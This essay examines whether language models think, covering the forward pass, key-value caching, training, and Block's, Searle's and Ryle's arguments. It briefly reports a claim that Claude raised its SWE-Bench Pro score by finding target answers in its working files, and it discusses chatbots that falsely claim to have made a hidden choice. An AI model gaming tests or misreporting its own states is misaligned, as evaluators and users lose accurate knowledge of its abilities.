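# Do Language Models Think, or Only Match Inputs to Outputs?

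## How a language model produces text, and what is in dispute

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or part of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by training the network on an enormous amount of human writing. These systems converse on almost any subject, write working programs and solve competition mathematics problems. Researchers disagree about whether any of this involves thinking.

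Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two camps. One credits the models with human-like cognitive capacities, and the other attributes their performance to memorisation and shallow pattern matching. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London gave the mildest form of the sceptical worry in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2024), writing that talking to such a system "can create an illusion of being in the presence of a thinking creature". A stronger version holds that a model trained to predict human text learns to reproduce the written results of thinking. On this view, thinking is what happens between input and output, and the model has nothing there. The usual reply is that predicting human text well requires something between input and output, and that researchers can now observe it.

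Both sides are making claims about a mechanism, and the mechanism is simple enough to follow by hand.

### One prompt, step by step

Take a prompt from Shanahan's 2022 preprint of the same paper: "The first person to walk on the Moon was".

The program first splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. Each token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each word here is one token, for nine in total. The program replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (2,560 in Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model). At this stage, "Moon" gets the same vector in every sentence.

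The nine vectors then go through a stack of layers: 32 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 126 in the largest model of that family. Each layer does two jobs. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. For the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, the layer multiplies by three matrices of weights to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, give the rest of the calculation:

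$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + \dots + e^{s_{ii}}}, \qquad o_i = a_{i1}v_1 + \dots + a_{ii}v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, $s_{ij}$ is a score for how well the key at position $j$ matches the query at position $i$, and the $a_{ij}$ are those scores turned into shares that add up to one. The better the match, the more of position $j$'s value goes into the mix $o_i$. This is how the vector at "was" can come to include information about "first", "person" and "Moon". The sums stop at $i$, so no position uses text to its right. The layer then uses a small network of its own to transform each position's vector separately, and the results go to the next layer. All these intermediate numbers are the model's internal states.

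After the last layer, the program converts the vector at the final position, "was", into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A good model will put most of the probability on "Neil" and spread the rest over other tokens such as "an" or "American". One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

The forward pass ends with the probabilities. Separate code then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It appends "Neil" to the text, which now has ten tokens, and the forward pass repeats. This time "Armstrong" is the most probable token. This continues until the code picks a marker that means "end of text" or the text reaches a length limit.

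### What carries over from one token to the next

The common claim that a model starts from nothing at every token is only partly true, and the part that is false matters for the dispute.

In practice, the server keeps a key-value cache of the keys and values that every layer computed for the first nine tokens, so the second forward pass computes new vectors only for "Neil". Attention compares the queries for "Neil" with the stored keys of earlier tokens, including "Moon" and "first". Later steps therefore read earlier internal states. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving*, put the cache of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, at 256 kibibytes per token. At that rate, the cache for the forty-character Moon prompt takes up 2.25 mebibytes.

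Each key and value in the cache is a fixed calculation from the tokens up to that point, so anyone who has the tokens and the model's weights can recompute it. Servers do this routinely. When memory runs short, they may interrupt an answer, discard its cache, and later rebuild it by running the prompt and the words written so far through the model as a single prompt. Someone waiting for the answer would notice a pause. Shi and colleagues studied this process on olympiad mathematics problems whose answers had a median length of 17,089 tokens.

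Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this equivalence directly in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. They had six small models (135 million to 4 billion weights) generate 30 tokens twice by greedy decoding, once with the cache and once reprocessing the whole text at every step. All 30 tokens matched in all six models, and generation without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. This is a modest test, but it only confirms what the arithmetic already implies. On large installations, the recomputed numbers can differ very slightly from the originals. The saved text must also include the randomly drawn tokens, because they can't be recovered from the weights alone.

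Two recent papers draw conclusions from these facts that sound opposed but answer different questions. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the token sequence as the only thing that persists between steps. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, finds rich "quasi-psychological connections" running from token to token through attention. The saved text is enough to resume an interrupted answer, but explaining why the model produced "Armstrong" requires looking at the internal states the forward pass used, including the stored ones. Even if those states could be recomputed from the text, the model would still have to compute them, and they would still affect the output.

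However, a model cannot go back and revise what it computed at "Moon", because later tokens do not change earlier states, a property that *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) sets out formally. Information also moves only upwards through the layers, so what the top layer computes at one position can reach the bottom layers of a later pass only through the token that the loop draws. This is one reason developers train models to write out intermediate text before an answer. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When old text drops out of this window, the internal states computed from it are lost too. *LiveMem* (2026) points out that the old material can then affect later output only if some surrounding system retrieves it, or something derived from it, and puts it back.

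Not every design works this way. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a model that keeps a learned summary outside the visible text and updates it as it goes. Something the model took in earlier can therefore affect a prediction even after the words are gone from the visible text. The claim that you could rebuild everything from the text in front of the model holds for the standard design but would be false for this one.

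### What training settles and what it leaves open

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, they run the network over a corpus of websites, books, articles and code that often holds trillions of words. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. This process, called next-token prediction, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly.

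Next, in post-training, the developers train the model further on sample prompts with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may come from human preferences, or from checking whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

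Reinforcement learning changes what the probabilities mean. Garrin McGoldrick illustrates this by comparing two chess programs, an example Stephen Downes cites with approval. Given a position, one program outputs the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other outputs the move most likely to win, having learned partly from games it generated itself. Both output a next move, but it would be odd to call the second a predictor of moves, because it isn't predicting any player's moves. In a 2022 footnote, Shanahan wrote that a fine-tuned model is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human text, slightly perturbed. That was fair for the light fine-tuning of the time, but it is harder to maintain for models that developers have rewarded extensively for being right, regardless of what a human would have written.

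Even if pre-training still does most to shape a model, as a sceptic can argue, it doesn't follow that prediction is all that goes on inside it. Given the text "347 + 586 =", a network could assign "933" a high probability because it has stored that string or because its layers carry out an addition. The training program scores only the probability, so it rewards both equally. We therefore can't infer how a network predicts from the fact that it was trained to predict. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the "redescription fallacy". The blogger Scott Alexander makes much the same complaint in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He adds that if a model is a next-token predictor, then at the same level of description a person is a predictor of the next bit of sensory data.

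If the training objective does not show that a model lacks thought, it also does not show that the model adds numbers rather than recalling memorized sums. The only way to find out is to examine the trained network.

### The model and the system around it

Strictly speaking, a language model is a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next token. It produces no text until someone builds a program around it. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes such a program as a series of layers. An inner loop draws tokens and appends them to the sequence, and an outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Further layers add image input, then tools such as web retrieval and a Python interpreter, and then cameras and robot arms. Even a plain chatbot adds text that the user doesn't see. In Shanahan's illustration from 2022, the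 user asks which country lies south of Rwanda, and the system puts a hidden script before the question. The script introduces a conversation between a human and a clever, knowledgeable AI, which makes a correct answer the likely continuation.

Whether a claim about thinking is true can depend on whether it describes the network alone or the whole product. If a chatbot multiplies two long numbers by writing a line of Python and running it, the interpreter did the multiplication and the network only wrote the code. A claim that is true of the network alone, such as that it is passive or has no memory of yesterday, may be false of the product that people use.

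These levels are easy to confuse. In his original paper, Shanahan argued that a bare model does not "really" know anything, because all it does is sequence prediction, and readers took him to mean that chatbots are *just* next-token predictors. He has since rejected that reading. He says he was discussing when words like "belief" are appropriate, and he thinks they become more appropriate as systems gain ways to observe the world and act on what they find.

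### Three meanings of "it only matches patterns"

The commonest deflationary remark about language models can mean three quite different things.

It can mean that the model retrieves stored answers. In the pure case, the model would be a lookup table, a list that pairs each possible input with an output and computes nothing else, like the conversing machine in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. No language model is a lookup table of this kind, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^45 possible nine-token prompts, more than any network could store. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that this capacity is limited and that models produce text found nowhere in their training data. Retrieval may still explain particular answers, especially to well-known questions like the one about the Moon.

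Matching inputs to outputs can also mean applying shallow regularities, surface cues that usually go with the right answer. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a program that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will write "is", while one that tracks the subject will correctly write "are". The nearest-noun rule still gives the right verb in most English sentences. More careful sceptics say that models interpolate, doing well on cases close to their training examples and failing on cases far from them. This version is the one worth debating because it makes predictions that can be tested. It could also be true of one task and false of another. The evidence on verb agreement goes against it, but small changes in wording have sharply reduced performance on some reasoning tasks.

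Finally, "matching inputs to outputs" can mean that the model computes a function from input to output. This is true, but it is also true of a pocket calculator, a chess program and, if its current state counts as an input, a human brain. It therefore can't be a reason to deny thought to one of them in particular. Many bad arguments start from this true claim and conclude one of the disputed ones, using the word "only" in place of the missing reasoning.

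### Three questions

Whether a model thinks is a separate question from whether it has conscious experience, and answering the first would not settle the second. People appear to do much of their reasoning without being aware of it, so a process might count as reasoning even if no experience accompanies it. Millière and Buckner see suggestive evidence that language models reason, on some accounts of reasoning, but report an emerging consensus that current models are unlikely to be conscious.

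With consciousness set aside, the dispute about thinking comes apart into three questions.

1. Is there an intervening process, something that happens between input and output and causes the output? In a trivial sense there must be, since the layers compute something. The serious question is whether the internal states do identifiable work, such as holding an intermediate result, so that changing a state changes the answer in the way one would predict.
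2. Does that process deserve the name of thinking? This depends on what the word requires. Some philosophers demand that a thinker take its premises to support its conclusion, and others settle for much less, so two people can agree on every measurement and still give different answers.
3. Does it resemble human thinking? A process could earn the name and be quite unlike ours. It could also resemble ours in its mistakes while reaching them by another route.

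## The argument that thought lies between input and output

The sceptics' case usually starts from thinking in general and comes to language models late. Written out, it has five steps.

1. Thinking is a process that goes on between input and output and causes the output.
2. Two systems can give the same outputs by different processes.
3. So a system can match a thinker's outputs without thinking.
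4. Language models only match inputs to outputs.
5. So language models do not think.

The second step is not quite enough for the third, because two people can do the same sum by different methods and both be thinking. The argument also needs a case in which one system thinks and another gives the same outputs but plainly does not think. Ned Block described the best-known case in 1981.

If his case works, it shows only that outputs cannot settle whether a system thinks. The first three steps don't depend on any facts about language models. The fourth is an empirical claim about what happens inside them, and the other steps don't support it. If outputs don't reveal the process, they can't show that it is missing either, so a sceptic who relies on the third step can't establish the fourth by reading what models write.

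### Same answers, different processes

An example from the blogger julianrdcosta's *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* illustrates the second step. It compares two chips that multiply single digits. One is a memory with 100 cells. The cell for 8 and 7 holds 56, and the chip reads it out. The other chip does arithmetic. In binary, 7 is 4 + 2 + 1, so the chip multiplies 8 by each part and adds the results, 32, 16 and 8, to get 56. Someone who only types in digits and reads the answers can't tell the chips apart. But a wrong number in one memory cell spoils one product, while a fault in the adding circuit spoils many.

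Neither chip thinks, so the example doesn't yet supply the case the argument needs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined an hour-long typed conversation. English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations could fit into the hour. A very large team of programmers goes through all of them, keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. To make the replies convincing, the team imitates a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

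The machine that uses the tape is very simple. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and types the fourth sentence. This goes on until the hour is up. Another version stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each thing the judge might type at each point.

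The machine gives a sensible reply to whatever the judge types. Block nevertheless concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. He drew from this a doctrine he called psychologism, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it.

He also answered the complaint that he was just giving "intelligent" a new meaning. In his example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. Most people who found this out would stop crediting Jones with the good play, and they wouldn't need a new definition of intelligence.

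Block's doctrine doesn't require a thinker to work the way people do. He imagined Martians who talk, trade and write for our journals but process information quite differently, and he said it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. The tape machine shows only that one kind of process isn't enough for intelligence. Block said it lacks "richness", which may mean the use of general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admitted he couldn't say much more about what richness is.

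Block thought his machine was unintelligent because its processing was elementary, not because people wrote all its lines. In a footnote, he argued that it would be just as unintelligent if the same tape had come into being by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He also thought that a machine with real mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. So getting everything from human writing is not enough to put a language model in the same class as Block's machine, because that depends on what the model does with the writing.

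### How large the table would have to be

Block roughly estimated the size of his tape. He assumed that there are $10^{30}$ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and that an hour of conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives $10^{1500}$ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

For a language model, even nine-token prompts are too numerous to store, and the gap widens quickly with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 100 tokens is

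$$50{,}000^{100} = (5 \times 10^{4})^{100} \approx 10^{470}.$$

A very large model has roughly $10^{12}$ weights. Even if each weight could hold a complete answer, the model would have room for only one prompt in $10^{458}$. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if excluding them halves the exponent, as in Block's estimate for sentences, $10^{235}$ prompts remain, far too many for the model to store. julianrdcosta calculated the size of such a table for Pythia-12b, a fairly small open model that takes in up to 2,048 tokens. Listing its outputs for every possible input would take about $1.8 \times 10^{9641}$ bytes, while the model itself takes up about 40 gigabytes.

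None of this undermines Block's argument, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that only requires the machine to be logically possible. The same disagreement came up over consciousness. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made an argument that involves swapping a language model for an equivalent table, and julianrdcosta objected in a post that nobody could build the table. Someone, apparently Hoel, replied that this is a bad reason for ignoring a counterexample. The reply is right about matters of principle. But anyone who says that an actual model works like Block's machine is making a claim about a physical object, and the arithmetic shows that this claim is false.

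The arithmetic doesn't refute the claim that a model works by shortcuts. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist, uses shortcuts to answer any possible sentence while storing very little. Block describes a version written in two hundred lines of BASIC. It looks for keywords in a fixed order of importance. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" gets a stock question about fathers. The program can also turn "You don't agree with me" into "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" When nothing fits, it has replies such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" Block suggested that a machine with a fairly small number of conversation trees and a set of such tricks might do as well as most people, since people get bored and ramble.

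A sceptic who accepts that a language model is not a lookup table can still argue that it uses a very large collection of tricks. Calculating how large the table would have to be cannot rule this out, because the model could still be anything between ELIZA and a system that works out its answers.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that intelligence might be the ability to respond sensibly *without* needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block's machine would then fail, and any machine that converses well and fits in a building might pass. Block replied that this definition supports his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also offered another counterexample, a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so moves a robot's fingers exactly as you would move yours. He thought the computer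 would not be doing philosophy when you would be. He admitted that he hadn't fully argued for this, and the example is much less convincing than the tape, because a simulation that detailed contains a counterpart of every step in your thinking, while the tape contains none.

### The claim that models only match

Some critics state the fourth step outright. In *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat calls the models "stimulus-response machines". He compares them to the theories of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained what people do by links between stimuli and responses, without inner mental states. On his account, a model stores only the probability of each token occurring in a context, and must learn each link between a context and a token independently.

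This is hard to defend as a description of a trained network. The network outputs one probability per token, but to get there it computes a vector of thousands of numbers for every position at every layer, and nothing in the design prevents those numbers from representing something other than a token's probability. If a model had to learn every link independently, it would fail on any prompt it had not seen before, which means almost every long prompt. Roitblat allows that compression lets a model generalise to similar contexts. But the dispute is about how it generalises, and he offers no experiment on the inside of a model to show that it does so crudely.

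Roitblat also borrows a line from Block, who mockingly asked his readers whether someone had long ago recorded both his arguments and their replies and put both in the readers' brains. Roitblat answers that developers trained language models on exactly such recordings. But training on recorded conversations differs from searching through them for a reply. Block's machine contains the recordings when it answers, whereas a language model has weights, and some of what they do is recall and some may not be.

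Roitblat's argument is stronger when it comes to test scores. He cites a recent report that Anthropic's model Claude owed part of its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, to finding the target answers in the files it was working on. This is a real example of the argument's third step and a good reason to distrust scores, but it is not evidence of what Claude does when there is no answer to copy.

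### Turing, Ryle and judging by behaviour

Some philosophers would reject the argument's first premise. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing saw that the game might be unfair to a machine that thinks very differently from a human, but he replied that we needn't worry about this objection if a machine plays well anyway. So he treated success as enough for his purposes, without taking failure to prove anything.

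*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) defends a version of this view for language models. It reads Turing as describing how people come to take something to be intelligent, and argues that this matters more than what intelligence really is. Rapaport may well be right about how people will talk, but people tend to credit machines with too much. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. Block asked whether a machine's having thoughts could depend on how gullible its interrogators are.

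However, Turing's game can involve hard questioning. Rapaport points to a passage where Turing likens it to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Oral examinations work because a student who has memorised answers runs out of them when the questions keep coming. Block's imaginary machine never runs out, but no real machine could have a memorised answer to every question. Hard questioning is therefore better evidence about real machines than Block's example might suggest, although a machine with a large collection of tricks could still survive a good deal of it.

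Gilbert Ryle made a deeper objection in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that calling glass brittle means only that it breaks easily, and does not name an inner event that causes the breaking. Likewise, calling a performance intelligent describes the person's skills and habits, not a hidden episode behind the performance. He supported this with a regress argument. If acting intelligently always required first consulting a rule in one's head, a person could consult the rule intelligently or stupidly, and doing it intelligently would require another consultation before that, without end.

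The regress is a good argument against the idea that every intelligent act needs an earlier act of deliberation. It doesn't rule out that some process causes the act, since a cause need not be another intelligent act. For example, glass breaks easily because of how its atoms bond, whatever "brittle" means. A consistent follower of Ryle also seems bound to count Block's machine as intelligent, since the machine has every conversational skill, but few people are willing to accept that conclusion.

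### The case for looking inside

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tried to judge a real model, GPT-4, largely by what it did. They gave it tasks in mathematics, coding, law and psychology, some modelled on tests for people, and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) argues that such tests are much weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person.

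His example is the false-belief test, which checks whether a child realises that another person can believe something untrue. When the child points to the right place, psychologists infer that something similar is happening in the child as in an adult who passes. This inference is justified because they already know from anatomy and evolution how alike the two brains are. Nobody has that background knowledge about a language model. The model has also trained on an enormous amount of internet text, which may contain the test.

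Grzankowski's other example suggests a limit to his argument. Clever Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. Investigators tested him with and without a crowd, with and without blinkers, and with questioners who did or did not know the answer. Hans did well only when the questioner knew, because he was reading people's unconscious movements. The investigators learned this from his behaviour alone. Well-designed behavioural tests can distinguish two processes whenever they lead to different behaviour in some situation, and with real systems they usually do, as Grzankowski concedes for Hans.

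The case for looking inside is therefore practical. A researcher who tests behaviour has to guess which rival explanations to rule out, and it is easy to miss some with an unfamiliar machine. Examining the process is more direct and does not prejudge the answer. Grzankowski discusses experiments on small models and judges the process in one of them to be closer to mechanical pattern matching than to thinking.

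### Searle's room

John Searle thought that finding a process between input and output would not be enough to show that a system thinks, at least if the process is a computer program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he discussed a program from Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it, although that was not in the story.

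Searle imagined himself doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches are background information about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

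Unlike Block's machine, Searle's room can contain any program, however sophisticated. Searle argued that symbols identified only by shape have no meaning for whoever manipulates them. He concluded that running a program can never by itself give a system intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. He still held that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines that think. He thought other materials might think too, if they had the same causal powers as brains.

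The most common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and stacks of paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this doesn't quite follow. If he really ran such a program in his head, his head would contain two sources of answers, one that knows about hamburgers in English and one that deals with them only in Chinese. If we asked him in English whether he understood Chinese, only the first would answer. Searle found it absurd that the second could understand, but his reason, that its symbols mean nothing to it, assumes what he had set out to prove.

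Our intuitions about the room may also be unreliable. For a model with $10^{12}$ weights, all of them in use, producing one token takes about a trillion multiplications and as many additions. At one operation a second, the man in the room would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single word or part of a word. Searle would say that speed is irrelevant, and he may be right. But it seems obvious that nothing in the room understands because we picture a man with a rule book, and that picture is very unlike the computation it stands for.

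In another reply, Grzankowski tries to explain where meaning could come from, using an idea from the philosopher Fred Dretske. On Dretske's account, an internal state represents a feature of the world if it reliably occurs when that feature is present and learning gives it a function because of that correlation. The state's meaning then helps explain what the system does. A trained network could in principle acquire such states without an engineer assigning them. Whether this amounts to meaning in Searle's sense is disputed, but researchers can at least look for such states.

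If Searle is right, the fifth step is true of every program, however rich the process inside, and the fourth step is unnecessary. Experiments on a model's internal states would then be irrelevant. This is a serious drawback, because Searle never identified the causal powers he thought brains have, and so gave no way to test whether something else has them. Block opposed judging intelligence by behaviour, but unlike Searle he held that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. He thought this depends on whether the causal relations among their states mirror those among ours.

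### Two senses of "medium"

Arguments about whether models think often go wrong because "medium" has two meanings. It can mean the process that connects input to output, or the material that someone thinks in, as a sculptor works in bronze. The second is usually called the vehicle of thought.

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed what thought is made of in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He wrote that when he thinks in language, he does not have meanings in his mind alongside the words, because the language is itself "the vehicle of thought". Jerry Fodor took the opposite view in *The Language of Thought* (1975), arguing that people think in an inner code that is not English or any other spoken language. He noted that animals and infants solve problems without speech. He also argued that a child learning what a first word means has to guess and check, and needs some code in which to frame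 the guess.

If words can be the vehicle of thought, some of a language model's thinking might take place in the intermediate text it writes before an answer. If thinking needs an inner code, we should look for it in the vectors in the model's layers. But neither view settles whether a model has an intervening process of the right kind. A system could write pages of reasoning that have no effect on its answer, and a system that reads and writes only words could do a great deal of processing in some other format in between. People often mistake "It only deals in language" for a claim about that processing, when it describes only the input and output.

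Wittgenstein's view of language did not lead him to accept the idea of thinking machines either. In a passage from the 1930s that Rapaport quotes, he said that the sentence "A machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as though someone had asked whether the number 3 has a colour.

### The hidden-choice test

In *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, Jahrens and Martinetz (2025) try to prove from the design of language models alone that the models have no thoughts outside the text. They start with a game of rock, paper, scissors. The user asks a chatbot to pick one and keep it secret, and the chatbot replies that it has chosen. The user then asks what it chose. The issue is whether the chatbot had chosen anything before that question.

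Researchers took a conversation in which ChatGPT-4 claimed to have chosen rock, paper or scissors, and continued it three times from the same point. The continuations gave different choices. The researchers argue that if the chatbot had already chosen, the probability should have been concentrated on one of the three words. If all three were still real possibilities, it had not made a choice and its statement was false.

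From this they develop a general definition. A thought is hidden information that affects the output and that the visible input does not already determine. They measure it with a quantity called conditional mutual information. Write $X$ for the text so far, $S$ for the model's internal state, $Y$ for the next output, and $H$ for uncertainty in bits:

$$I(S;Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid S, X)$$

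The measure is how much less uncertain you would be about the output if you could see the internal state as well as the text. Suppose a person playing rock-paper-scissors has secretly settled on rock, and all three options look equally likely to the other player. The other player's uncertainty is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Someone who could read the person's mind would have no uncertainty, so the measure is 1.58 bits. Suppose instead that a language model gives each of the three words a probability of one third. The text determines the model's internal state, so seeing the state as well leaves the uncertainty at 1.58 bits, and the measure is zero. It will be zero for every standard language model and every conversation, whatever the model is doing.

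The mathematics is correct, but the definition has a serious flaw. It implies that a person who correctly multiplies 17 by 24 in their head has not had a thought. The person may get 340, then 68, and add them to reach 408. The 340 is hidden, and it helps to cause the answer. But the question determines the answer, so seeing the 340 can't reduce the uncertainty of anyone who has the question and can work it out, and the measure is zero.

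But the formula measures what an observer could learn, not what causes what. For example, if you know that someone pushed the first domino in a row that never fails, learning that the middle one fell tells you nothing new about the last. Yet the last one would stay up if the middle one were removed.

A person whose brain is fully deterministic passes the test in a single game, because her choice depends on much in her past that the other player can't see. But if the record is extended to include everything that ever reached her senses and the exact state in which her life began, it determines her choice. The measure then falls to zero, and by this definition she has never had a thought, although nothing in her has changed. A language model seems to do worse only because its complete record is short and easy to read. A die under a cup, however, passes the test, because the hidden number will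 affect what you see and nothing visible determines it.

Jahrens and Martinetz require this indeterminacy to separate thoughts from reflexes, biases and character traits, and they propose giving a model a random vector at the start of each conversation. If the developers printed that vector on the screen, it would count as visible input, and under their requirement the model would no longer have thoughts.

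Their fallback argument is that even if deterministic thoughts counted, training would stop a model from settling on one option, because it teaches the model to reproduce the spread of choices that many different people would make. That is a reasonable expectation for a base model, but it is a prediction about behaviour and no longer a proof. A model that later training has pushed into always picking rock would contradict it. They also concede that a model could write its choice in text hidden from the user, which would solve the problem if the surrounding program keeps that text for the next turn.

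The game still reveals a real failing. A chatbot that says it has chosen when it hasn't is wrong about itself, and a model that can't settle on an approach until it writes one down has to prepare for several at once. Jahrens and Martinetz come close to a better criterion when they discuss randomness. If a developer fixes the random seed, which settles every draw in advance, then in a sense the chatbot's answer exists before the user asks for it. They reply that this would not be a real choice, because changing "what did you choose?" to "what is your choice?" might change the answer. A person who has settled on rock will say rock however you word the question. The requirement is that an internal state controls the answer across different wordings, whether or not randomness is involved. Researchers can test for such a state by changing it and seeing whether the answers change with it.

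## Which inner processes would count as thinking

A pocket calculator has a process between input and output, but hardly anyone would call it thinking, so finding such a process in a language model is not enough to show that the model thinks. We also need to know what makes a process thinking. Many philosophers hold that thinking consists at least partly of inference, which is moving from one thought to another because the first supports the second. Someone who believes that it rained last night and concludes that the ground is wet has made an inference. If the word "rain" just brings umbrellas to mind, that is an association, which depends only on the two having been paired in the past.

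### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT does not think because thinkers are by nature rational and ChatGPT would not be. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set the argument out like this:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

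The argument is valid, since nothing can be both rational and not rational. Its premises depend on defining a subject as rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference as correct if its starting beliefs entail the conclusion or make it more likely.

Stoljar and Zhang defend the claim that thinkers are rational by imagining someone whose evidence never supports their conclusions. They say it would be better to assume that this person isn't thinking than that they think so badly. They don't claim that this is true by definition, and they allow for the systematic errors that psychologists have found in human judgement. But the example is too extreme to support their definition, which excludes anyone who is right less than half the time. That definition would exclude a gambler who misjudges six bets out of ten, even though the gambler is obviously thinking.

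Stoljar and Zhang argue that if a language model did think, it would not be rational, because its evidence is about tokens and not the world. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France and it answers "Paris". The belief behind the answer, if there is one, would be that the word "Paris" often follows the words "the capital of France is". Drawing a conclusion about a city from that belief about words would be like concluding that Rome is small because "Rome" is a short word. Stoljar and Zhang allow that the model's conclusion might also be about words. The inference would then be correct, but the model still wouldn't be thinking about the world.

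However, facts about words can be good evidence about the world. If a historian finds a hundred letters by different people that all call the same lost town the capital, she has good reason to believe that it was the capital. People usually write that Paris is the capital of France because it is, so the frequency of the phrase makes it more likely that Paris is the capital. A correct inference requires no more than that. The concession about words is a bigger problem for the argument, because a model whose inferences about tokens are mostly correct is rational by Stoljar and Zhang's own definition. The argument would then show at most that the model thinks only about tokens.

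Even if a model receives only tokens, its internal states could be about other things, just as people form beliefs about tables and chairs although their eyes receive only light. Whether they are depends on what those states track and what they do.

### Bad inferences are still inferences

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the premise that thinkers are rational. They distinguish a rock, which is not rational because it doesn't reason at all, from a person who is irrational because they reason badly. Being irrational means making incorrect inferences. An incorrect inference is still an inference, unlike a fake diamond, which is not a diamond. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's proof doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. Since making inferences is a way of thinking, an irrational model would be a thinking model.

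This is right, but it doesn't fully answer Stoljar and Zhang. They could agree that anyone who makes bad inferences is thinking, and still ask why we should say that something makes inferences if it never makes a good one. That doubt has little force against current chatbots. They often reach conclusions that follow from what the user has told them, and the dispute is about how they do so.

Gottlieb and colleagues check their point against three accounts of inference. Paul Boghossian holds that to infer something, you must *take* your premises to support your conclusion. You can be wrong about that support and still be inferring, just as you can see a straight stick as bent and still be seeing the stick. He denies that taking requires thoughts about your own thoughts, but it is hard to say what minimum it does require.

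Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a less demanding kind of inference, which can happen quickly and without awareness. It requires thoughts built from parts, as sentences are built from words, and a rule built into the system that responds to how the parts are arranged, whatever they are about. One such rule goes from "X is F" and "if X is F, then X is G" to "X is G", whether X is a chair or a sofa. The rule can also be a bad one. Someone who reasons "if it rained, the ground is wet; the ground is wet; so it rained" has followed a rule, even though something else, such as a neighbour's hose, could have wet the ground.

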